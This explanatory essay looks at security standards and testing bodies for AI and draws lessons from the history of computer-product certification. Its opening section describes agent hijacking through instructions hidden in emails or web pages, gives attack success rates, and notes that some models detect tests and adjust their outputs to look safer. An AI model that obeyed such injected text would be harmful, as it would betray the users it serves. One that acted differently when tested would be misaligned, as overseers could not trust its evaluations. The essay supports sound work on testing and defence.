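# Security-oriented standards and testing institutions for AI systems

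## What changes when a test assumes an opponent?

Security-oriented standards for AI systems are written requirements for how a system should hold up when somebody attacks or misuses it. Testing institutions are the laboratories, companies and public bodies that check systems against these requirements. Two prominent public ones for AI are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both examine large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and the agents that developers build on them, in which a model reads email, browses the web or runs code for a user.

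Product testing predates AI, and engineers designed most of it around accidents. A laboratory boils a kettle a few thousand times, counts the failures and estimates how often kettles of that design will fail in use. The estimate is reliable because hardly any owners try to make their kettles fail. When someone is trying to make a product fail, the same count no longer reliably predicts how often it will, and the institutions that rely on the count have more to do.

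### Accidents and attacks

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes two traditions that developed separately. Safety work tries to prevent a system from harming the world around it, and mostly assumes that nobody wants the harm. Security work protects the system against people who want to break or exploit it. A product can do well on one and badly on the other. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that is safe under normal conditions but that a hacker can take over remotely.

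Lin and colleagues also give an example from computer networking. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message. If noise corrupts the message, the checksum Bob computes won't match the one he received, so he knows something went wrong. But the checksum is useless against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can compute a new one for her altered version. Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to catch Eve's changes.

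Safety and security engineering also treat probability differently. Accidental faults tend to recur at fairly stable rates, so enough data gives a decent estimate, except for rare, unforeseen events. Attackers change their methods and target the system's weakest points. Qi and colleagues write that a fault that ordinary use triggers once in a million times may be one that an attacker can trigger every time. Safety engineering minimises the average loss over some distribution of inputs, while security engineering minimises the largest loss an adversary can cause by choosing the input. A system can have a very low average loss and still be certain to fail on the worst input.

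The boundary between safety and security has grey areas, since some people feed chatbots hostile inputs out of boredom, and usage varies. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, counts malicious use as a safety risk. Qi and colleagues are less concerned with the labels than with the risk that policymakers will interpret "safety" narrowly and write rules that leave out attackers. They point to a US National Science Foundation research programme on safe learning systems that explicitly excluded work on securing those systems against adversaries. They also counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security" in one language model's 2023 technical report, and none of the five referred to attacks on AI. Translation adds to the confusion because Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both ideas.

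The opposite mistake is to discard every safeguard that a determined attacker can get past. (Safeguards are measures, such as trained refusals and filters, meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help.) A filter that fails against experts can still prevent a good deal of accidental harm, and Qi and colleagues want testers to score it separately for each purpose.

### What a clean result is worth

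Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 prompts, drawn at random from ordinary use, and gets no harmful answers. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which stays above 5% for any p below about 0.003. The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Drug researchers estimate the same limit with a shortcut called the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that zero adverse events among n patients puts the upper limit on the risk at 3/n.

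Now let somebody else send 1,000 random prompts to a model that fails 0.3% of the time. The chance that at least one of them draws a harmful answer is

1 − (1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 95%.

The 95% figure appears twice because the 0.3% is defined as the failure rate at which 1,000 prompts would all come back clean only 5% of the time. At that rate, another 1,000 prompts have a 95% chance of finding a failure. The real rate may be far lower than 0.3%, but the test cannot show this. To keep this very unsophisticated attacker's chance of success below 5%, the tester would need a rate under about 0.005%, and establishing that takes roughly 58,000 clean prompts, 58 times as many as the attacker sends.

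In practice, evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They use a more general form of the formula, in which each query has its own probability of producing the bad behaviour and the chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). A few queries with unusually high probabilities usually account for much of that risk. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries rises, so a tester can extrapolate from a small sample. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of misuse cases. This method improves on reporting "no failures found", but for misuse it still assumes an attacker who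 draws queries from a fixed pool and learns nothing from the answers.

Real attackers learn from the responses they get, change their wording, keep what works and share it. CAISI measured how much this matters in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025. In agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that the agent will read, and the agent carries them out. CAISI tested agents running an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers (testers who play the part of an attacker) from CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks against this model using one set of tasks, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time against the same model.

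*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar comparison for defences rather than models, and its result points in the same direction as CAISI's. Several products that let through few attacks from a fixed test set let through up to 50% once the attacker could revise them. The 50% figure comes from 40 cases selected as vulnerable, while the fixed test used 420 cases, so selection probably explains some of the gap.

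The repeated-attempts formula can also mislead in the other direction, because it assumes that every try is independent and has the same odds. That assumption held for the random prompts above, but it doesn't hold for repeated attacks on the same few targets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates by number of attempts on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) has another chart with such rates for newer models. The last column below applies the formula to the single-try rate.

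| What the testers attacked | One try | Several tries | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Schneier on Security) | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Schneier on Security) | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent, five malicious tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 80% in 25 | over 99% |

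The formula overestimates the attacker's success every time, probably because some targets give way quickly while others resist, and repeated attempts on a resistant target gain the attacker little. Testers therefore have to measure success over many attempts, since nobody can reliably calculate it from the single-try figure. The table also gives some grounds for optimism about defence, since fifteen tries against Opus 5 succeed less often than one try against Sol. Adversarial testing, in which the tester searches for inputs that make the system fail, can distinguish a sturdier product from a weaker one, but it has not yet found a product that nobody can break. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* records at least one success against every model in a public contest where more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models.

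### Three opponents

The outside attacker is the familiar opponent. Fraudsters, spies and bored teenagers all qualify, and what limits them is access, skill, time and money.

A developer who wants to pass the test poses a different problem. The developer knows the product better than any tester, often supplies the version for testing, and may have seen the test before. It can get a favorable result without outright cheating by choosing the test conditions. Anthropic's published figures for Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed by VentureBeat, show how much those conditions matter. In a constrained coding environment, a prompt-injection attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface and used extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic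 published all of these figures, but a company that published only the first would have badly misled its customers without stating anything false.

The third opponent is the model under test. Calling it an opponent stretches the word, since no person need have intended anything, but the effect on the test is much the same. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes models that detect when they are being tested and in some cases adjust their outputs to appear less dangerous. Scores can also mislead when a model doesn't detect the test. On a set of 40 cybersecurity exercises, CAISI identified three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 found the answer in solutions posted online, so the score overstated its skill.

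Precautions against one opponent can help another. Publishing a test in full lets outsiders check its quality, but it also lets the developer train on it.

### Saying who the attacker is

Calling a system "secure" has no meaning until someone specifies the attacker. A threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill, time and money they have. Lin and colleagues break the problem into an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants it and a vulnerability the adversary can use. The threat model describes the asset and the adversary, and testers look for the vulnerability.

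An online shop whose customer-service agent reads incoming email, looks up orders and sends replies might have the following short threat model. The attacker is a fraudster with no inside help. He wants other customers' personal data, or a way to send phishing messages from the shop's address. He can email the agent as often as he likes, at almost no cost, but cannot see its instructions or the model's internals. He can copy published attacks and adapt them over a week or so. Corrupt employees and theft of the model are out of scope.

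Most of the test design follows from that paragraph. The attacks should arrive by email. Testers should have many tries and adapt between them, so a single-attempt success rate is the wrong figure to report. It would be relevant if the shop blocked a sender after one suspicious message and new addresses were hard to get. Testers should also count each harm separately. CAISI's 57% average covered tasks as different as sending an innocuous email and stealing a user's files for ransom, and a low success rate at stealing files may matter more than a high one at sending the email.

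### From the standard to the penalty

A test result reaches the public through a chain of institutions, and an opponent makes each one's work harder. A standards body or legislature writes the requirement, and someone turns it into a test method. A laboratory that an accreditation body has recognised as competent carries out the test. A certificate follows, then surveillance of the product in use, then enforcement if something is wrong. Specialists call the steps up to the certificate conformity assessment, though in some fields the maker just declares that the product complies.

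The standard needs to state a threat model and define failure. Qi and colleagues describe a dispute over chatbots that attackers have tricked into giving bomb-making instructions. Critics say the instructions are too naive to be dangerous. A security specialist answers that the broken guardrail is itself the failure, whatever the quality of the instructions. Either position is defensible for a given product, but if the standard doesn't choose, two laboratories can read the same transcript and reach opposite verdicts.

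For accidents, the ideal test is a fixed procedure that any laboratory can repeat to get the same number. CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% is a good reason to distrust fixed procedures for security. A security test could instead specify the number of testers, their skill, how many days they have and what access they get, and leave the choice of attacks open. Results would be less repeatable, because two competent teams will find different things. That seems acceptable, though it will make disputes over failed products harder to settle.

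When a test assumes an opponent, accreditors have to assess the skill of individual testers as well as the laboratory's paperwork, because a weak team that finds nothing produces a report that looks just like a strong team's report on a good product. An accreditor could tell the teams apart by having each laboratory test a system with planted flaws. It should also ask who pays for the testing, since a developer that can choose its laboratory has a reason to pick the one that finds the fewest flaws.

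The certificate is for the relying party, meaning whoever bears the loss if the product fails, such as a buyer, an insurer or the public. Nobody can guarantee that a product is secure, so a more accurate certificate would state that, as of a given date, a team of given skill had spent a given number of days attacking a named version with named safeguards switched on and had not got in. The Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying computer products, takes a roughly similar approach by grading the effort of an attack. A certificate limited to one version and setup goes out of date quickly, because a new model version or a newly connected tool can invalidate the result.

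Surveillance after release usually means watching for complaints to accumulate. Attacks can spread much faster than faults from wear and tear, because one person can publish a method and thousands can use it the same day. The same attack can also work on several products. In the competition data, CAISI found that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones. A flaw reported in one company's model is therefore a reason to retest its competitors' models, but a surveillance system that tracks each product separately would miss that connection.

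An outside attacker helps the developer most during enforcement. A regulator or court traces an accident back to a defect, but after an attack the company can blame a third party who caused the harm deliberately. Qi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, in the United States, a company that had followed best practice on safeguards might escape liability on those grounds, and added that no settled best practice existed for resisting such attacks. A standard that required adversarial testing would give courts something to measure a company against. If the developer games the test, the enforcer instead needs the power to obtain the product without warning, as customers get it, and test it again.

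## How did certification of computer products work, and did it make them secure?

The insurance industry was testing security products long before anyone tested the security of computers. In 1894 US insurers, worried about fires from electric lightbulbs, set up a joint laboratory that became Underwriters' Laboratories, and in 1913 it began approving security products. Anderson (2020) describes the method in *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering. An evaluator puts a fixed amount of effort into looking for flaws and writes a report, and the laboratory then approves the product, rejects it or asks for changes. When Anderson and his colleagues helped evaluate a burglar alarm for small shops and houses, they were allotted two person-weeks.

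The resulting rating describes how well a product resists a particular attack. If guards arrive in five minutes, for example, a lock rated to resist picking for ten should hold until they come. Insurers also have a reason to want honest ratings, because they pay for many burglary losses, although their laboratories get much of their income from testing fees.

Security ratings become outdated when attack tools improve. Anderson writes that in 2000 a laboratory might have required a lock to resist picking for ten minutes but set no requirement for bumping, another way to open a lock without its key. By 2010, better tools had made bumping a major threat. Similarly, a modern angle grinder can open bank vaults with a ten-minute rating in much less time. Insurers' laboratories in some countries, such as Germany, have withdrawn certificates as attacks improved. American laboratories seem reluctant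 to do so, perhaps because they fear lawsuits.

### The Orange Book

In the 1960s computers began serving several users at once, and US defence agencies needed to keep users without clearance away from secret files. A Defense Department task force under Willis Ware reported in 1970 that the technology of the day couldn't do this. In *How Certification Systems Fail*, Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) trace most of the banking industry's security certification standards back to the Ware Report.

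Ware's group already wanted regular penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system, and wanted outsiders to carry out some of them. Schaefer's employer, the System Development Corporation, sold such tests, and he recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the testers usually got in. Clients then asked for quick patches, which introduced new flaws that made the systems easier to break into the next time. But the attacks taught researchers which designs held up better.

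The Defense Department turned these lessons into a ranking of systems, which it published in August 1983 as the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*. It was commonly called the Orange Book, after the color of its cover. The counts in the table come from Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* and include repeat evaluations of the same product.

| Class | Main addition | Evaluations, 1984–98 |
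|---|---|---|
| C1 | Controls on which users can open which files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual accountability and a log of security events | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels that the system enforces | 28 |
| B2 | A search for hidden channels, and severe penetration testing | 6 |
| B3 | A minimal, tamper-resistant security core | 5 |
| A1 | Formal verification of the design | 4 |

The largest change came between C2 and B1. In a C system, a file's owner decided who could read it. B systems enforced labels such as Secret and Top Secret, so even a hostile program running on behalf of a cleared user couldn't copy secret text into a file that uncleared colleagues could open. Higher classes let an agency keep a wider range of classification levels on one machine. A B3 system, for example, could hold Unclassified, Confidential and Secret files together.

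Penetration testing began partway up the scale. In an early draft, B1 developers were expected to have removed any serious flaws that such testing found. The severe version began at B2, and 61 of the 76 evaluations in the table were below that level. Smith (2013), who worked on a system meant for class A1, describes C2 in *TCSEC* as mostly a matter of features, with little concern for how well they would hold up.

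An evaluation centre inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, tested vendors' products free of charge and put those that passed on a list for government buyers. Like the insurers' laboratories, it had the advantage that its testers worked for the people who would suffer if a product failed. But an evaluation could take two or three years. Anderson writes that evaluated products were always obsolete, so the market stayed small and prices stayed high, the opposite of what the department had hoped for.

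Vendors also struggled to predict what the evaluators would accept. A 1982 draft of the criteria named IBM's RACF, an add-on that controlled access to files on mainframes, as an example of a C2 product, but in 1984 the evaluators gave it the lower C1 rating. Lipner, who had reviewed drafts of the criteria, recalls that RACF did not guarantee that new files contained nothing left over from deleted ones. Schaefer, who was the centre's chief scientist and handed IBM the certificate, blames an audit log that customers wanted to be able to switch off. The accounts may differ because both were recalling events from long ago.

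Evaluators and vendors argued about the meaning of the Orange Book's criteria in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". The centre treated its interpretations as case law. Each took weeks to years and tended to add a requirement, which insiders called criteria creep. Some vendors cancelled products because the hardware had gone out of date while they waited. A good security test probably has to leave a lot to the testers' judgment, and the Orange Book's history suggests that someone then needs to settle disputes quickly.

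### Why the Orange Book failed

Lipner's explanation is mainly a lack of demand. The centre expected vendors to pass at C2, add secrecy labels to reach B1 and then build the systems it really wanted. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had passed at B2 or above. Commercial customers had no use for secrecy labels, and the government was too small a market to change how vendors built their products. Even military users had trouble with the labels. In a Naval Research Laboratory experiment, a message system that strictly enforced them was almost unusable. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled its high-security system in 1990 for lack of buyers.

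The centre scaled back its goals to a campaign called "C2 by '92", backed by a policy that agencies handling national security information had to use C2 systems. Evaluations increased, but other countries had set up their own schemes because the NSA's was open only to American vendors, and companies now faced having the same product evaluated twice. An international scheme replaced the Orange Book at the end of the 1990s.

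Schaefer puts more weight on the process. He thinks slow and overcautious evaluation drove vendors away, because nobody could tell them what it would cost or how long it would take. There were also too few experienced people, and many of them preferred building systems to checking other people's. He still defends the ranking, because a procurement officer with no technical training could use it. But he admits he couldn't get the centre's director or most of its office chiefs to use the products on their own list.

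Both explanations are plausible, and each problem would have made the other worse. Schneier (2001), in *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World*, gives a third explanation that overlaps with both: testing was expensive, a few laboratories controlled it, and the ratings didn't suit civilian buyers. The service itself was free, but vendors had to pay staff or contractors to write design documents for the evaluators.

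It's harder to say whether the evaluated products were more secure. Features that C2 required are common today, though Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway. Smith's project spent 211,000 labour hours on the secure core of a system built to the requirements of A1, the highest level, and never finished the evaluation. When the developers built a military mail filter on this core, ordinary testers found far more flaws in a 90-day count than the formal assurance team did. Formal methods found violations of the properties they were set up to prove, but much of what makes a practical system work can't be specified formally.

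Roger Schell, one of the Orange Book's main architects, disagreed with Smith about this. He said at a 2013 panel that a properly evaluated system should never need security patches, and he and some NSA veterans pointed to a machine at the agency that had run for 20 years without a patch. Smith replied that nobody had shown the machine stayed secure throughout. A lack of known break-ins is weak evidence of security for the same reason that a clean test result is, especially at an agency that few outsiders get to attack.

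### Letting vendors pick the laboratory

European countries combined their evaluation schemes in the early 1990s under the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC). Anderson says they wanted to help their defence contractors compete with American ones. Under ITSEC the vendor, rather than the government, chose and paid a licensed commercial laboratory to do the evaluation.

Anderson calls this a pernicious innovation. Vendors shopped around for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions, charged the least or finished soonest. In theory governments could withdraw the licence of a laboratory that cut corners, but Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case where this had happened. They also report that laboratories with high standards complained that those standards lost them business. The later schemes kept one safeguard, a government body that reads the laboratory's report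 and decides whether to grant the certificate.

The change did deal with the queue. The Orange Book scheme completed 76 evaluations in 15 years, whereas Smith found that its international successor was completing 200 to 300 a year from 2007 onwards. Even Murdoch and colleagues, who criticise the results, accept that there were good economic reasons for the change.

### What happens in a Common Criteria evaluation

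The United States and its allies developed the Common Criteria in the mid-1990s to replace their national schemes. When Lipner wrote his history, 17 countries ran evaluations under it and nine more accepted the results. Its main innovation was to let different kinds of product have different security goals. The Orange Book had assumed that everybody wanted to protect military secrets. Common Criteria requirements have been written for smartcards, voting machines and the tags that record when a rubbish bin was last emptied.

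PIN terminals, where shoppers insert a bank card and type a PIN, show how the steps fit together. Somebody, often a group of companies, first writes a threat model, which describes threats such as a criminal adding a bug that records PINs. They turn this into a protection profile, a document of several dozen pages that sets out what any product of this type must do. The profile for PIN terminals requires the device either to detect such a bug with high probability or to respond automatically so that the attack fails. It also lists the measures meant to counter each threat.

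A manufacturer then writes a security target, which applies the profile to one product and describes features such as its alarm switches and its wire mesh against drilling. A licensed laboratory checks the product against the security target and reports to the national authority, usually the defensive arm of an intelligence agency, which grants the certificate.

Certificates also carry an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1, which requires only a test that the functions work, to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design. The level measures how rigorously the laboratory examined whatever the security target covered, and buyers can easily misread it. A product with a high level may still protect very little if its security target is modest. Few commercial products go above EAL4, and Anderson counted 85 products at EAL6 or higher among 1,472 in 2020. An EAL4 evaluation cost between $150,000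 and $350,000 and took 9 to 25 months, according to a 2006 report by the US Government Accountability Office that Smith cites.

Attack potential is a separate measure, and the closest equivalent to the insurers' ten minutes. It scores the effort an attack needs, based on factors such as time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment. The profile for cash machines, for example, requires resistance to an attacker with "moderate" attack potential. The score depends on the easiest attack the evaluators can think of, so it can be much too high if they miss an easier one.

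### Scoring an attack on a payment terminal

Laboratories missed a security flaw in two of the most widely used PIN terminals in Britain. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008), in *Thinking inside the box*, bought examples of the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme online for less than $20 each. Both had passed Visa's evaluation, and the Ingenico had also gone through a Common Criteria evaluation for APACS, the British banks' trade association.

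Visa's rules are a simple version of attack scoring because they set thresholds in hours and dollars. A terminal had to meet at least one of four requirements.

| A terminal passes if | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Defeating its tamper detection would cost over $25,000 per device | They bypassed the detection with a bent paperclip on one model and a needle on the other |
| Someone or something would detect a PIN-stealing bug | The Ingenico raised no alarm, and a hidden compartment had room for the bug |
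| Inserting the bug would take over ten hours | Attaching the wire took minutes, with practice |
| Inserting the bug would cost over $25,000 | The parts were a paperclip or needle, some wire and a small recording circuit |

Neither terminal met any of the four. The researchers repeated the Ingenico attack in a London shop for a BBC programme, with the owner's consent, and captured the card details and PIN of a journalist who had agreed to take part. These were enough to make a magnetic-strip copy that would work in some cash machines.

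Any system that scores attacks by the time they take needs a rule on whether to count the time spent finding the flaw. Experts may need weeks to find a flaw that a shop assistant can then exploit in ten minutes. Visa's wording covers the time to insert the bug, which seems right for a mass-market product because only one person has to find the flaw. If evaluators also counted the research time, they could give a high score to an attack that anyone can copy.

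Most of the terminals' individual protections worked as intended, and both models kept the banks' cryptographic keys fairly secure. The weak point was the line between the card and the terminal, which carried the PIN unencrypted. An industry insider told the researchers that the parts of a closely related product had met or exceeded best practice, but that nobody had told the designers how their part fitted into the whole. The relevant specifications and test documents ran to more than 3,600 pages. Drimer and colleagues proposed adding a short public document that lists the threats and which component deals with each.

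They also blamed incentives. Shops bought terminals from a list that the banks had approved. If a terminal failed, a customer could lose money, because banks routinely accused customers of carelessness or even complicity. The customer, who was the relying party, had no say in the choice of terminal or laboratory.

APACS responded to the study by denying that the evaluations were defective and refusing to withdraw the terminals. It said that tampering was harder than the researchers claimed and that criminals had simpler methods. Even if both claims were true, the study had still found that the terminals failed their own requirements. APACS also refused to name the laboratory. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that oversaw the Common Criteria in the UK, pointed out that the Ingenico was only "evaluated" and not "certified", meaning that a licensed laboratory had tested it but no government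 body had checked the work.

The Ingenico terminal had not gone through the step meant to keep laboratories honest, so its failure can't show that the full Common Criteria process would have missed the flaw. It does show that vendor-paid testing without that step can miss such a flaw, and that a scheme can lose control of how its name is used. Two terminals are also too few to estimate a failure rate for certified products in general.

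### The parts nobody tested

FIPS 140, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched in 1994, is the American standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware and software that store keys and encrypt data. Independent laboratories do the testing. Cryptosmith's *Computer Security Product Evaluations* reports that buyers in the US and Canada accept no substitute for it, and describes certification as a form of due diligence rather than a guarantee. Even a fully certified device can fail if an attacker goes through a part that the certificate didn't cover.

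One of Anderson's two complaints about FIPS 140 is the gap between its top two levels. A manufacturer can reach level 3 by setting the circuit in epoxy, which an attacker can sometimes scrape off with a knife, while level 4 is so hard to reach that only a few devices have met it. Many manufacturers aim for what they informally call "level 3.5", but this isn't in the standard, so the official levels don't help buyers tell these products from weaker ones at level 3.

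His other complaint is that it covers the device's hardware but not the applications that run on it. IBM's 4758, a module that banks used to guard their most sensitive keys, reached level 4 with layers of tamper-detecting mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. Bond showed in 2001 that an attacker could ignore all of these. The banking software on the module was supposed to stop any one person from extracting a strong key protected only by a weak one, but it let a user join two weak keys into one that counted as strong. Someone who had already cracked both halves, which took two days at the time, could use the combined key to extract the module's other keys and read them. The evaluators had thoroughly tested the hardware and core software, but not the banking software, which contained the rules that the banks relied on.

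Under the Common Criteria, vendors have a good deal of influence over what an evaluation leaves out. Anderson says that they write protection profiles around what they can do easily, and may include the code that starts a device while excluding most of its operating system. The European rules on digital signatures led to a similar result. Evaluators certify the smartcard or server module that signs a document, but not the computer that displays it to the user. If a virus swaps the document, the certified device will produce a valid signature on the wrong one.

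### Uneven laboratories and stale certificates

Countries that belong to the Common Criteria are supposed to accept each other's certificates, so a vendor can look for a lenient laboratory abroad. Anderson writes that insiders consider Germany almost impossibly strict, the Netherlands moderate, and laboratories in Spain and Hungary lenient. He presents this ranking as industry opinion, not measurement. An evaluation in Germany may cost three times as much as one in Hungary. He adds that officials can't discuss the ranking in public without offending an ally, which would explain why nobody has published a comparison. Giving the laboratories products with planted flaws would show fairly cheaply whether the ranking is right.

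Patches caused a more basic problem, because a certificate covers only the version that the laboratory examined, and many commercial products get security patches every month. Buyers must choose between the certified version, which has flaws that attackers may already know about, and a safer, patched version that no laboratory has examined. The NSA's centre had the same problem in the 1980s, when products were several releases out of date by the time they passed. It created a lighter process for updates to products in the lower classes, but hadn't agreed on one for B2 and above by the time Schaefer left. Anderson says that neither the Common Criteria nor FIPS 140 can cope with monthly patches, and that the payment card industry's standards are the only available ones that can.

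The most direct evidence on whether certification worked comes from Lipner, who reports that when independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". He gives no figures, and the comparison may be unfair if researchers concentrated on popular products and those were also the ones vendors had submitted for evaluation. Still, the scheme's members seem to have reached a similar conclusion. They decided that detailed examinations based on extensive design documents brought no benefit, and in 2014 the American branch said that broad evaluation of operating systems wasn't worth its cost.

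The members replaced those examinations with narrow lists of features and tests that each feature works. Industry groups, with some input from governments and academics, now write one shared profile for each type of product. Anderson thinks vendors have captured this process outside Europe, and gives the example of Japanese "secure" fax machines that don't encrypt faxes and only behave as fax machines should. Feature tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, which addresses part of the complaint about the old system, but they don't measure how well a product resists attack.

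### Where certification did better

Smartcards are the strongest evidence that certification worked. Anderson credits the Common Criteria with limited success in specialised markets such as smartcards, electronic signature devices and the modules that hold cryptographic keys, where industry rules or laws require vendors to get certified. For a while, a committee of European intelligence agencies known as SOG-IS kept the testing laboratories honest. Its members had the skill to judge a laboratory's work, which ordinary buyers lack.

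A smartcard is also a small product with a fairly clear job, so it's harder to leave the important part out of the evaluation. In the PIN terminal study, the thief intercepted the PIN on its way to the card's chip, so the chip wasn't the weak point. The IBM module's hardware also held up. These cases and the terminals' well-guarded bank keys suggest that attack-based testing makes the tested part harder to break, and that attackers then look for an easier part. This is an inference from a handful of products, and nobody seems to have measured the effect systematically.

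Anderson accuses smartcard makers of pressing laboratories to demand that all cryptographic products come from development sites with no connection to the internet. This is awkward for ordinary software companies, which rely on online services, and Anderson believes the purpose is to keep them out of the market. Smartcard profiles also strongly emphasize keeping the chip's design secret, although most real attacks didn't depend on knowing it. A strict requirement may therefore reflect the existing practices of established companies rather than the methods attackers use.

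### Two verdicts

In 2008 Anderson compared Common Criteria evaluations to a rubber crutch, which has many uses as long as nobody puts serious weight on it. By 2020 he was calling such schemes moribund, and noted that Britain had withdrawn from the Common Criteria in 2019. He now judges assurance by whether capable people have attacked a product hard enough, and by how long and how diligently the vendor will keep patching it.

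Baker, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, published by Microsoft, is a little less harsh. He calls security standards backed by testing "at best a partial success", but also the closest thing anyone has to an answer after sixty years of trying. He sees the failures as a matter of politics and policy, and expects them to be very informative about how AI safety and security standards will succeed and fail.

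Most of the evidence supports Baker's account of the causes. Engineers knew how to protect the line inside the Ingenico terminal, and a survey written with help from the company's engineers had described that type of weakness before the Cambridge study. The problems lay in who chose the laboratory, what it had to examine and who could see the report. An AI standard that copied the Common Criteria's documents almost unchanged could still fail in the same ways.

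Anderson's point about patching may matter even more for AI systems, which developers can change at any time. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that a scheme should require recertification when criminals become more capable, instead of waiting for a certificate to expire. Judging by CAISI's hijacking tests, AI agents could need recertification often. A scheme that takes nine months per product couldn't keep up, so retesting would have to be much quicker and probably narrower.

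Murdoch and colleagues also question whether manufacturers should be free to choose the laboratory and the level of certification when people other than the system's owner rely on the result. A shopper using a PIN terminal was in that position, and so is someone whose emails a company's AI agent reads.

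## How did regulators of cars and medical devices take on security?

Computer certification was designed from the beginning to protect against spies and thieves. Regulators of cars and medical devices had spent decades working to prevent accidents, and had almost no experience with attackers when manufacturers began connecting these products to the internet. The European Commission wanted to know how these connections would affect safety regulation, so Leverett, Clayton and Anderson (2017) studied road vehicles, medical devices and the electricity industry in *Standardisation and Certification of Safety, Security and Privacy*.

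### Safety experts and security experts

In October 1971 British standards writers published the dimensions of a "British Standard finger", a probe that gave every laboratory the same way to check whether someone could touch a live part of an appliance. Leverett and colleagues found laboratories that were good at this kind of safety testing and others that were good at breaking into computers, but very few that could do both. They had seen many safety experts dismiss attacks as outside their job. Some standards also left out attacks, including IEC 61508, which covers safety-critical electronics in many industries and concentrates on limiting the probability of failure.

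Repeatable tests can miss rare faults even when nobody is attacking. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, had six accidents between 1985 and 1987, and three patients died. The fault appeared only when the operator entered settings with a particular timing, and nobody could reproduce it until a hospital physicist had experimented for long enough. Attackers search for such faults deliberately. Leverett and colleagues therefore want testers to explore instead of following a script, and to try large numbers of random inputs as well as the conditions behind past accidents.

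Regulators were short of people who could judge such work. As far as Leverett and colleagues knew, no device regulator employed a security expert, and most employed no engineers of any kind. Manufacturers didn't have many security experts either. *Standardisation and Certification of the 'Internet of Things'* (2017), a shorter paper from the same project, estimates that a large maker of power equipment might have three or four among 10,000 engineers.

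The American electricity industry had security rules, but some companies avoided them. The rules covered any power station that could start up while the rest of the grid was down. Operators couldn't pass the cost of compliance on to customers, and some plant managers removed their stations' ability to start this way. Some transmission operators disconnected equipment from internet-type networks, which took it outside the rules, but left dial-up and Bluetooth connections in place. These changes made the grid harder to restart after a blackout and did little to protect it from attack. The reports come from a 2008 conference and from informants, so they don't show how common the practice was. They do suggest that rules for "critical" systems are likely to lead some companies to make their systems look less critical.

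### Would compulsory penetration tests be enough?

Leverett and colleagues thought it would be worthwhile for every safety regulator to require an independent penetration test before approving a product, but they saw several problems. A manufacturer that can choose its tester will look for a lenient one, as happened with the Common Criteria. A test of one device can also miss flaws in how two products interact, which each maker can blame on the other. Companies also tend to keep the findings to themselves. A tester may find a flaw in one company's equipment and advise the company to report it, then find the same flaw at another company a few weeks later because the first one refused.

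They put more weight on what happens after a product goes on sale. They recommended requiring manufacturers to declare that their products are secure by default and can be patched remotely, and wanted regulators to hold companies to the international standards for receiving reports of flaws and fixing them. Safety laboratories and penetration testers should, in their view, study incidents together, because working on shared problems seemed the best way for the two groups to learn from each other. They also proposed a new European agency to lend security engineers to regulators that couldn't hire their own. They expected some companies to abuse compulsory updates, for example by bundling a brake repair with software that plays adverts at red lights.

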